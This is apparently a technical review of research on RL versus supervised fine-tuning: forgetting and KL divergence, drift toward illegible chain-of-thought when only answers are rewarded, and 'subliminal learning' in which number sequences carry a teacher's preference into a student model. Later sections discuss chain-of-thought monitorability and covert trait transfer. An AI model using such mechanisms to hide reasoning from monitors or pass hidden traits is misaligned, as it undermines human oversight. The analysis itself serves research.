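Shenfeld and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem. Suppose that there are finitely many possible responses, that the reward is 0 or 1, and that the available policies form a convex family, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the family is also in it. Under some further conditions, policy gradient converges to

π† = argmin KL(π ‖ π₀)

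where the minimum is over the available policies with an average reward of 1. In words, it finds the fully correct policy closest to the starting model.

The proof treats training as two alternating steps. The first discards the wrong responses and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which gives the closest distribution that is always correct. To see why, let π(· | correct) be this rescaled distribution. For any distribution q that is always correct,

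KL(q ‖ π) = KL(q ‖ π(· | correct)) − log π(correct)

The last term does not depend on q, so the divergence is smallest when q equals π(· | correct). The second step moves the policy as close to q as the family allows, which is the same as SFT on the correct responses. The cycle then repeats.

Language models with a maximum response length have finitely many responses, and many automatic checks give a reward of 0 or 1. The assumption about the family of policies fails because a neural network cannot in general reproduce every mixture of two of its policies. The detailed proof instead uses an exponential family, which combines log-probabilities rather than probabilities, but Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form one. The proof also assumes that every response has positive probability and that some available policy is always correct. These assumptions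 conflict unless every response is correct, so the result can only describe a limit that training approaches.

Small gradient steps also distort the balance between correct answers, even without a neural network. Suppose the model answers "12" (0.4), "twelve" (0.2) or "13" (0.4), and the checker accepts both correct forms. The fully correct policy closest to the original would use "12" two thirds of the time and "twelve" one third. But the average update to a correct token is its probability times the current error rate, which is 0.16 for "12" and 0.08 for "twelve". With small steps, "12" therefore makes up about 81% of the correct answers when accuracy reaches 95%, and about 89% at 99%.

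The theorem allows incomplete steps only if their errors have a finite sum. In this example, the errors shrink roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps, so their sum grows without limit. Policy gradient therefore doesn't find the closest solution here. It still favours a close one, since always writing "12" has a divergence of 0.92 and always writing "twelve" has a divergence of 1.61.

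### Where KL divergence and forgetting come apart

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). SFT used responses written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and filtered for correctness. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

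| Model | Method | IFEval gain / drop | MMLU gain / drop | Countdown gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
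| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE, here the plain policy gradient without a baseline, generally learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. This supports the four-way test's conclusion with evidence from more tasks and larger models. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following.

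However, Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. Across two small models, three methods and three tasks, the correlation was 0.52. Squaring this gives 0.27, far below the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, although the two figures are not directly comparable. The 0.52 measures a straight-line relationship over 18 results pooled from different tasks, with divergences from 0.4 to more than 1,200. Taking logarithms of the divergences raises the correlation to about 0.62.

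The bigger problem for the KL account is that, within a task, KL divergence did not reliably predict which of the study's two kinds of SFT would cause more forgetting. GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop, but in four of the six combinations of model and task, the kind of SFT with the lower divergence had the larger drop. For example, Llama-3.2-1B lost 28.9 points after SFT on the larger model's MMLU responses, with a divergence of 48.4. After SFT on its own correct responses, it lost 34.6 points, even though the divergence was only 39.3.

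In *GFT* (2026), SFT had the largest divergence on the training data and the most forgetting, while GRPO stayed close to the starting model. This provides some support for the KL account, but it is again a comparison between different methods, for which both accounts predict the same result.

### How recent the model's own text must be

Chen and colleagues also tested Self-SFT, which is SFT on the starting model's own correct responses. It caused far more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. In *RL's Razor*, 1–0 Reinforce also trained on the model's own correct answers, but it worked nearly as well as GRPO. These results need not conflict, because 1–0 Reinforce samples new answers throughout training, whereas Self-SFT collects them once and repeats them for two epochs.

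The stored responses become off-policy as the model changes, and because only five were sampled per prompt, SFT could also teach the model their incidental wording. Reducing the learning rate tenfold made Self-SFT forget less, but it then fell short of the target accuracy even with more epochs.

Sampling new responses at the start of each epoch was enough to prevent most of the forgetting. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this method, called Iterative-SFT, reached accuracy similar to or higher than that of ordinary SFT on instruction following and MMLU, with little or no forgetting. SFT on responses saved during a GRPO run also came close to GRPO, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting.

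Chen and colleagues offer an intuition by modelling a policy as two bell-shaped peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT on new examples takes probability from the old peak to cover the target, while reinforcement learning moves the new peak towards it. In their simulation, SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old peak, and reinforcement learning lost almost none. When the model had only one peak, however, reinforcement learning lost slightly more than SFT (0.70 against 0.64). Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting in the two-peak model when the new target was far away.

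The comparison partly depends on the target each method is given. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a similar model, SFT on new examples alone drives the weight of the old peak to zero, but its target for reinforcement learning explicitly includes the old behaviour. Old and new responses also compete for the same probability in these models, whereas in practice they usually follow different prompts. The simulations therefore leave out the shared weights through which training on chemistry can change answers on other subjects.

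### Does reinforcement learning simply skip harmful updates?

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, propose a different explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images and text, on seven tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy on each task was on average 10.4 points below its best score with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. On the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT and was 48.3% with GRPO.

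These comparisons don't compare the methods at equal skill. On a medical image task, SFT reached 62.2% and GRPO only 41.3%, and SFT's learning rate was ten times GRPO's. Removing GRPO's KL penalty hardly affected average accuracy on the seven tasks but made training unstable. Removing chain-of-thought reasoning didn't cause severe forgetting either.

Lai and colleagues point instead to GRPO learning nothing from prompts that the model always answers correctly or always fails. SFT pushes the model towards the supplied answer on every prompt, including those it cannot yet solve. *RL's Razor* had described their explanation as learning from negative examples, and Chen and colleagues had described it as an effect of the advantage estimate. The June 2026 version of Lai and colleagues' paper argues that selective updates are the explanation.

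The other experiments count against selective updates as the main cause. REINFORCE without a baseline still updates on prompts the model always answers correctly, yet it causes little forgetting. Self-SFT causes a lot of forgetting, even though it skips prompts the model always fails because they yield no correct responses. When Lai and colleagues removed prompts the model could not solve before training, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. This result does not support selective updates as the cause, but it does not rule them out either, because the removed prompts may have included some that the model would have become able to solve later.

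### How much of the gap comes from the SFT data?

Many SFT runs in these comparisons use one response per prompt from a stronger model, which may put SFT at an unnecessary disadvantage. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines this by varying the source and amount of the data. The title refers to a claim by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement learning carries over to unfamiliar tasks, while SFT tends to memorise its examples.

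Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other reasoning benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct response per prompt did worse, whether the responses came from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. Responses from the reinforcement-trained model worked better than those from Qwen3-14B, and a mixture of 70% the former and 30% the latter worked best.

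But the reinforcement learning run had used eight responses per prompt. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct responses as that run had produced, about 39,000, most of the gap between the two methods disappeared. Adding about 98,000 incorrect responses, to match the run's total, closed it. SFT on 138,000 responses, 90% from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, did better than reinforcement learning. They suggest that a larger dataset includes more of the rare solution methods, some of which help on other tasks.

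This result weakens the claim that SFT inherently generalises badly. It doesn't show that SFT could replace reinforcement learning, because most of the text in the best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues also measured gains on other tasks from a low starting point, not the loss of abilities the model already displayed. Training on wrong answers may help a model reason in new settings and still damage its knowledge, and their experiments do not separate the two effects.

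Two other comparisons suggest that compatibility between the data and the student affects forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as the teacher. On a graduate-level science test, the Qwen model trained with SFT even outperformed the models trained with reinforcement learning.

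*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines which tokens cause forgetting during SFT. SFT data often contained tokens to which the model assigned a low probability while confidently predicting another token. Text sampled from the model contained few of these "confident conflicts". Leaving them out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the study's benchmarks. This is consistent with the SFT gradient being largest for improbable tokens. It also means that training on text the model didn't generate need not cause much forgetting if the loss omits the tokens that conflict most with the model's predictions.

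### Lost ability or changed format?

Some of the measured forgetting may be a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat responses, fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on arithmetic puzzles, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning. A model could score zero and still have most of its knowledge if it answered every request as though it were an arithmetic puzzle.

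The MMLU-Pro scores in Hou and colleagues' study also look suspicious. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after reinforcement learning and 1.1% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses. Questions on that test usually have ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. A score of 1.1% probably means the scoring program could not find an answer in most responses. Much of reinforcement learning's lead on this test may have come from teaching the model to finish with an answer in a form the program could recognise.

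Format is unlikely to explain everything, because the two methods also differ on a test that involves no answer format. Shenfeld and colleagues compared each trained model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the starting model's, using a similarity score on which 1 means that the paragraphs keep the same near neighbours. At similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. Still, a changed representation does not prove that knowledge is gone, and a benchmark score alone does not show whether the model has lost an ability or just no longer displays it.

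### How a change on one task could damage another

To explain forgetting, we need to know how changing a model's answers to one set of prompts affects its answers to others. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that individual training steps with a larger KL change also tended to point more towards worse performance on clothing. They acknowledge that they do not know why.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one possible mechanism, using a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. The classifier outputs the token with the highest score. Each token expresses one of two answers, A or B, and each answer has several equally correct wordings. Reinforcement learning rewards only the answer, while supervised fine-tuning also teaches the teacher's preferred wording.

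Suppose that on an old prompt, where A is correct, every wording of A scores 1.0 and every wording of B scores 0.8. A new teacher always uses the same wording for B but varies the wording for A. SFT raises the score of the favoured wording of B, and some of that increase carries over to old prompts that resemble the new ones. If 0.3 carries over to this prompt, that wording scores 1.1, more than any wording of A. The classifier now gives the wrong answer, although every demonstration was correct.

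Liang and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, SFT causes some forgetting for at least a limited period of training, while reinforcement learning causes none. Unrewarded choices of wording are therefore enough to damage correct answers. The proof requires fixed representations of the prompts, exact gradients for reinforcement learning, and a starting model with no preference among wordings of the same answer. Real models do have such preferences, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them, as with "12" and "twelve", so the guarantee of no forgetting does not apply to real models.

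Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the relevant divergence is the one on the old tasks. They prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

B · √(D/2)

where B is the range of the reward and D is the KL divergence between the old and new models' whole responses to that task's prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At a divergence of 2, the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. On this view, divergence on the new task predicts forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar enough.

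Luo and colleagues tested vision-language models on five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning also caused catastrophic forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty, which applies to the current task, did not prevent it and made the new tasks harder to learn. They suggest that Lai and colleagues saw less forgetting partly because their datasets were two to seven years older than the model, so the model may have already seen them. Reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore shrink on unfamiliar tasks.

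A large divergence on old tasks doesn't necessarily mean forgetting, since the formula gives only an upper limit. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept more of its earlier abilities after reinforcement learning than after SFT, even though reinforcement learning produced a larger KL divergence on the old tasks. The model also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in its original circuit for science questions after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT.

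The reinforcement learning run in that experiment started from the SFT model, so the experiment does not cleanly compare the two objectives. But it shows that output divergence can rise while performance does not fall, perhaps because the model has changed its wording without changing its answers. Preserved circuits could explain why, although the study found only an association and covered one small model.

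Reinforcement learning's advantage also has not been tested on the largest models. *RL's Razor* applied it only to language models with 3 billion parameters, and the models in *Retaining by Doing* had at most 8 billion. Larger models might have more room to learn a task without disturbing other abilities, but *RL's Razor* also trained models of up to 14 billion parameters with SFT alone, and those runs showed no sign of this.

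## What happens to reasoning text when only the final answer is rewarded?

Reinforcement learning can preserve a model's abilities and still change how it writes. Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before their answer, and RLVR usually checks only the answer. In several models, the reasoning has become strange. This is surprising because, if the wording of the reasoning has no effect on the answer, training does not push that wording in any direction on average, so a model should be able to become more accurate while its reasoning stays as readable as before.

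### Mixed languages and unreadable passages

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO and no prior supervised fine-tuning. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the language became less consistent during training. The reward kept it consistent, with comparable mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores.

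*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) still found language mixing in DeepSeek-R1 despite the reward, and suggests that mixing may be useful. When the researchers restricted reasoning to a script common in training data, such as Latin or Chinese, models did significantly better on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) measured which language the reasoning drifts toward, which DeepSeek did not do. It reports that under GRPO the reasoning reverts to the language that dominated the model's original training data. Performance in languages with little training data fell severely.

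Some reasoning passages are unreadable in any language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces an example that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. In it, fragments such as "Ear illusions" appear just before the ordinary phrase "Now final code steps". The paper also cites a 2025 study by Jose, who found illegible passages inside otherwise valid reasoning from several leading models.

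A milder form occurs in text meant for users. One example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models reads "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which in plain English would be "Only owners can merge". Sullivan and Koller call all such departures from ordinary usage "language drift", though they doubt that language mixing always counts, because bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence. None of these examples alone shows that rewarding only the answer was the cause.

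### How the answer's reward reaches the reasoning

Sullivan and Koller write that RLVR places no optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the policy gradient multiplies every token of a response by the same advantage, including the reasoning tokens. If z is the reasoning and y the correct answer to a prompt x, the expected reward is

R = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

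where the sum runs over all possible reasoning texts. Training can raise this sum by making the correct answer more likely after a given text, or by making helpful texts more common.

For example, suppose a model reasons about a Hindi question in Hindi with probability 0.8 and in English with probability 0.2, and succeeds 50% of the time in Hindi and 70% in English. The overall success rate is 54%. As with an opener that affects the answer, English gets an average push of 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.54) = 0.032. The checker doesn't score the language, but the push stays positive until the model always reasons in English. Hindi reasoning then disappears from the training text, and the reward does nothing to preserve the model's ability to produce it. This may partly explain what *Cross-lingual Collapse* reports.

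RLVR does not reward legibility for its own sake. It favours clear wording when that wording helps the model reach the answer. If a private abbreviation works equally well, training favours neither wording on average, and their probabilities follow a random walk. If the abbreviation works better, training makes it more common, whether or not a person can read it.

The random walk alone probably doesn't produce gibberish. The standard deviation of the random push on a token is proportional to √(π(1 − π)), where π is the token's probability, so it is about 50 times smaller when π is 0.0001 than when π is 0.5. To become common, a very odd wording therefore has to help the model earn reward, gain probability through the shared weights, or develop from wordings that were already fairly likely.

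Some evidence suggests that illegible text helps. Jose found that removing it considerably lowered performance, but this result is hard to interpret because the shortened reasoning may also have hurt performance by being unlike anything the model would write.

Besides legibility, one might want reasoning to be causally important and verifiable, two properties that *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes. Reasoning is causally important if the model used it to reach the answer, and verifiable if its steps are explicit and reliable enough to lead an outside reader to the same answer. The paper concludes that rewarding outcomes is not enough to ensure either property. More generally, rewarding only the answer does not guarantee that the reasoning will stay the same.

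### What the theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here P is the distribution of text that people would write, the average is over prompts x that people would write, and both distributions cover the reasoning and the answer together. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs hold for any fixed P that gives every possible text nonzero probability. In the proofs, a reinforcement learning run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and an SFT run is any sequence whose loss never rises.

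Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer provably permits unlimited drift in the reasoning text. The proof uses a mixture of the starting model and a policy that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, then gives the best answer. As that policy's share of the mixture approaches 100%, the reward never drops below its starting value, but the probability of ordinary reasoning approaches zero and the drift grows without limit.

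Suppose only two reasoning texts are possible, and people write the clear one 99% of the time. A model that writes it 1% of the time has a drift of about 4.5, and one that writes it 0.01% of the time has a drift of about 9.1. Both models get the same reward if their final answers are the same.

This proves that the reward does not rule out such a model, but not that training would produce one, because the sequence can jump to any policy with a reward at least as high, including policies that gradient steps would never reach. The proof also leaves out the KL penalty that some trainers add. Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR permits drift but does not itself cause it.

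For SFT, they prove that the drift has a finite limit. The loss is the average of −log π over the texts in the data, so a text that makes up a share q of the data always has a −log π of at most the starting loss divided by q. With a starting loss of 2, that limit is 20 for a share of 0.1 and 2,000 for a share of 0.001. A limit of 2,000 does little to keep text readable, since it allows the text's probability to fall to e^(−2000).

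The limit is finite only because the proof assumes that the data's underlying distribution gives every possible text a nonzero probability. The limit also depends on how far that distribution is from human language, so it protects readability only if the training text is readable. SFT on strange text can teach a model to write strangely. DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses, are a likely example. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found more language mixing in them than in the models they started from.

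Sullivan and Koller's claim with the largest practical consequences is that limiting drift also limits reward. They prove that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. The best possible policy always gives the most likely correct answer and assigns all others zero probability. People give every answer some probability, so this policy's drift is infinite. Mixing a little of it into the best policy within the limit raises the reward, so the mixture must exceed the limit.

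The proof holds even if the reasoning does not change. Suppose that people answer "12" 90% of the time and "13" otherwise, whatever reasoning they wrote, and that the model's reasoning has the same distribution as theirs. If the model answers "12" 99% of the time, its drift is 0.14. At 99.9% the drift is 0.37, and if the model always answers "12" the drift is infinite. All of this "language drift" comes from the model getting the answer right more consistently.

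Splitting the divergence into two terms makes the problem visible:

KL( P(z, y) ‖ π(z, y) ) = KL( P(z) ‖ π(z) ) + E[ KL( P(y | z) ‖ π(y | z) ) ]

The notation omits the prompt for brevity, and the average is over reasoning z that people would write. Limiting only the reasoning term would not lower the maximum reward, because a policy could in principle write reasoning exactly as people do and then always give the best answer.

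Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers but argue that it still counts as drift. When people struggle to solve a problem, their reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers. If a model kept writing such reasoning but followed it with correct answers, it would be using the words in a new sense.

That seems right about such a model, but a model could also write correct reasoning that people can follow but seldom produce, such as a good proof. This counts as drift too, because the definition covers any departure from how often people write something. If people use two equally clear wordings and a model always uses the same one, its drift is also infinite. So the theorem does not establish that readable reasoning lowers reward.

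There is little evidence on whether it does in practice. With DeepSeek's language reward, one smaller model scored slightly lower on coding, with no clear loss in mathematics. Sullivan and Koller did not test the claim experimentally, though they plan to.

### Legibility after training on school mathematics

They tested whether reasoning is less readable after reinforcement learning than after SFT. They used the base versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions. SFT trained on the solutions, while reinforcement learning used DAPO with a reward for the final answer. After searching for the best settings, they ran each method on each model with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

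The researchers measured legibility by how often other models could guess the answer from part of the reasoning. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave the fragments, without the question, to three other small models trained to follow instructions. A guess counted as a success if it matched the first model's final answer, even if that answer was wrong.

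The legibility columns below give the area under the curve of the difference between the two methods. A negative number means reinforcement learning produced the less legible text. The area adds up differences along the whole text, so it isn't a percentage of guesses. The two methods reached different accuracies, so the last column repeats the comparison with checkpoints of similar accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT | Legibility difference, best checkpoints | Legibility difference, similar accuracy |
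|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Qwen's low starting score understates how often it could already answer correctly. After answering, the base models went on to invent new questions and answer those too, and the checker read only the last answer. In another 41% of cases, Qwen's first answer was correct but a later one replaced it, so about two thirds of its gain could come from learning to stop. The corresponding figures for Llama and Gemma were only 6% and 2%, so most of their gain required something they could not already do reliably.

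Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when the task is new to the model. The reasoning they print from the Llama runs illustrates this. One problem asks what a dog's grooming costs after a 30% discount on $100. The model trained with reinforcement learning writes that the total cost of the dog is $100, subtracts $30, and concludes that the grooming costs $70. In another problem it writes "2 − 25 = 23". The final answers are correct, and the reward does not depend on whether the model writes "the dog" or "the grooming", so these wordings behave like unrewarded tokens.

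But Sullivan and Koller scored only the trained models, not the base models, so their measurements do not show that reinforcement learning made the reasoning less readable. SFT on well-written solutions may have improved the writing, while reinforcement learning left it roughly unchanged. A base model that scores 2% may well have already written about "the cost of the dog".

Clear reasoning can also score as illegible on this measure because it is wordy. In one example, the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning first restates the quantities in the question one by one, while the SFT model starts calculating immediately. Halfway through, the wordier reasoning contains fewer results, so its answer is harder to guess even though every sentence is clear. The reader models were probably also trained on many solutions in GSM8K's style, which would make the SFT text easier for them.

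However, the models' answers did depend on their reasoning. Sullivan and Koller replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length that it had written for another problem. In the first of the runs with reinforcement learning, the probability of the original answer fell by an average of 0.69 for Llama, 0.34 for Gemma and 0.90 for Qwen. The reasoning as a whole therefore affected the reward, and the gradient put pressure on it, even if many individual word choices made no difference.

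### Do separate runs drift in different directions?

If every run drifted towards the same new style, models from other runs should be able to read it. Sullivan and Koller tested this by replacing the three reader models with the other four runs of the same model and method. Runs trained with reinforcement learning were worse than SFT runs at predicting each other's answers for Llama (a difference of −0.17, or −0.15 at similar accuracy) and Gemma (−0.09, or −0.14 at similar accuracy), but much better for Qwen (+0.56, or +0.39 at similar accuracy).

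They conclude that each Llama and Gemma run drifted in its own direction, so a model trained on the same data might not read another's reasoning reliably. One would expect such drift if chance decides between wordings that work equally well, since the reward doesn't favour the same choice across runs. The SFT runs, by contrast, all imitated the same solutions.

A weak model may also have trouble reading another model's reasoning because it is worse at completing the calculation, rather than because the two models' styles differ. Matching the models' accuracy makes this explanation less likely, but answering full questions is a different skill from guessing an answer from a fragment.

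### Can reasoning drift while the model stays close to its starting point?

These results seem to conflict with *RL's Razor*, which found that reinforcement learning tends to reach a solution close to the starting model, so a model that starts out writing readable English should continue to do so. Sullivan and Koller answer that even the closest solution may not be very close to the starting model. Training only has to make existing behaviour more frequent when the starting model can already do the task, but otherwise it has to find new behaviour, which may bring new ways of writing. They cite conflicting studies on whether RLVR ever goes beyond behaviour the model already has, and side with those that find it does on new tasks.

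The size of the required change doesn't fully explain the pattern. The smallest KL divergence from the starting model that can raise accuracy from p to a is

a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − p))

For the average accuracies in the table, this gives about 0.80 for Qwen, 0.38 for Llama and 0.19 for Gemma. So Qwen had to change the most, yet its reasoning was no less legible than after SFT. It could make much of that change at a single point, by ending the response after its first answer, without changing its reasoning. Legibility seems to depend more on where the change falls within a response than on its total size.

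Gemma does not fit the novelty account neatly. It had the lowest starting accuracy, so the task was newest to it, but Llama had a larger legibility gap. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Gemma's frequent failures, since a model trained with GRPO-style methods learns nothing from a group of responses that are all wrong. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the experiment includes no model that would test it.

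Three models are also too few to separate the effect of the task's novelty from that of other differences between Qwen and the rest, such as their original training data. The models were far smaller than those with the most illegible reasoning, and GSM8K served as a hard task only because they were weak. Sullivan and Koller note that none of their runs produced text as opaque as the GPT-5 example.

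In larger models, the reward is unlikely to be the only influence on the reasoning text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data all affect how well people can monitor a model through its reasoning, though the paper relies on imperfect proxies.

### Should the reward cover the reasoning as well?

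Trainers can reward readable reasoning directly, as DeepSeek did for the language its model reasoned in. The reasoning tokens are then no longer unrewarded, and the reward pushes the model towards text that scores well, even if that text is a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Checking only the language carries less of this risk than judging the content.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This removes direct pressure on the reasoning, but rewarding the answer still puts indirect pressure on it.

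The guideline also does not describe all of OpenAI's past training. Graders had access to the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, according to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

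## Can text unrelated to a trait carry that trait into a model?

SFT teaches a model the author's habits along with the lesson, and reading the training text doesn't always reveal the source of a side effect. In April 2026, *Nature* published a study by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues in which a language model acquired a preference for a particular animal after training only on number sequences. A second model that already had the preference had written the numbers. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They call the model that writes the numbers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student.

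### Number sequences that carry a preference

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student. They gave the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) saying that it loves cats, then had it continue short sequences such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in the requested format and fine-tuned the student on them with ordinary SFT. The student never received the system prompt. After training, they asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 20 times each.

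After 25,800 training sequences, a student trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) named the cat 87% of the time, while one trained with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, named it only 3% of the time. LoRA trains fewer weights because it freezes the original ones and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, an addition of rank 1 has 8,000 trainable weights instead of 16 million.

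The acquired preference can also depend on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, the model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. A rank-32 student did so in 50.4% when tested with the default system prompt used in training, but in only 19.9% with a ChatGPT system prompt and 12.9% with none. The default prompt contains the name "Qwen". When the researchers switched off the LoRA addition only at that name, little of the effect remained. The change in behaviour therefore depended on a word in the system prompt, even though the loss mask leaves that prompt out of training.

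Questions about a favourite animal can also miss part of the change. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" to such questions but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday replies.

### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues prove that if the teacher and student start with the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about.

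The shared-weights formula from the start of the report helps to explain this. Let g_c be the gradient of the log-odds of "cat" after a question about animals, and g_n the gradient of the log-odds of "7" over "3" at some point in a number sequence. Suppose the teacher got its preference from a small step along g_c. That step also changed its log-odds of "7", in proportion to ⟨g_n, g_c⟩. A student that learns to reproduce the change moves along g_n by an amount proportional to ⟨g_n, g_c⟩, and its own log-odds of "cat" then change in proportion to

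⟨g_n, g_c⟩ · ⟨g_c, g_n⟩ = ⟨g_n, g_c⟩²

A square is never negative, so "cat" cannot become less likely.

For example, if a network has two weights, and g_c is (2, 1) and g_n is (1, −1), their inner product is 1. The teacher's weights move by (0.2, 0.1). This raises its log-odds of "cat" by 0.5 and its log-odds of "7" by 0.1, which takes the probability of "7" from 0.50 to 0.525. A student that learns the new probability exactly moves its weights by (0.05, −0.05), which raises its log-odds of "cat" by 0.05. If the preference had lowered the log-odds of "7" by the same amount instead, the student would have learned to write fewer sevens, and its log-odds of "cat" would still have risen by 0.05.

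If the student is a different network, the two factors in the product come from different models. The product can then be negative as easily as positive, and the effects of many positions tend to cancel. This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that preferences did not transfer between independently initialised models.

The theorem does not predict how strong the effect will be. In the example the student gets a tenth of the teacher's change, and the inner product could also be zero. The theorem also does not cover the many steps of a full training run.

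A shared starting model also helps a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of Pythia-160M that differ in their initial weights, the order of their original training data, or both. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
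|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The gains count only the students that beat every control, so they overstate the typical result. But students that shared neither property still beat the controls far more often than expected by chance. In OLMo models the contrast was smaller, with median gains of 9.6 points for identical models and 2.5 points for models with different initial weights and training data.

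### Which number tokens carry the trait

SFT trains a student to match its teacher's token frequencies. If a cat-loving teacher and a dog-loving teacher write a token equally often at some position, SFT gives their students the same push there, so that position cannot explain why one student ends up preferring cats and the other dogs.

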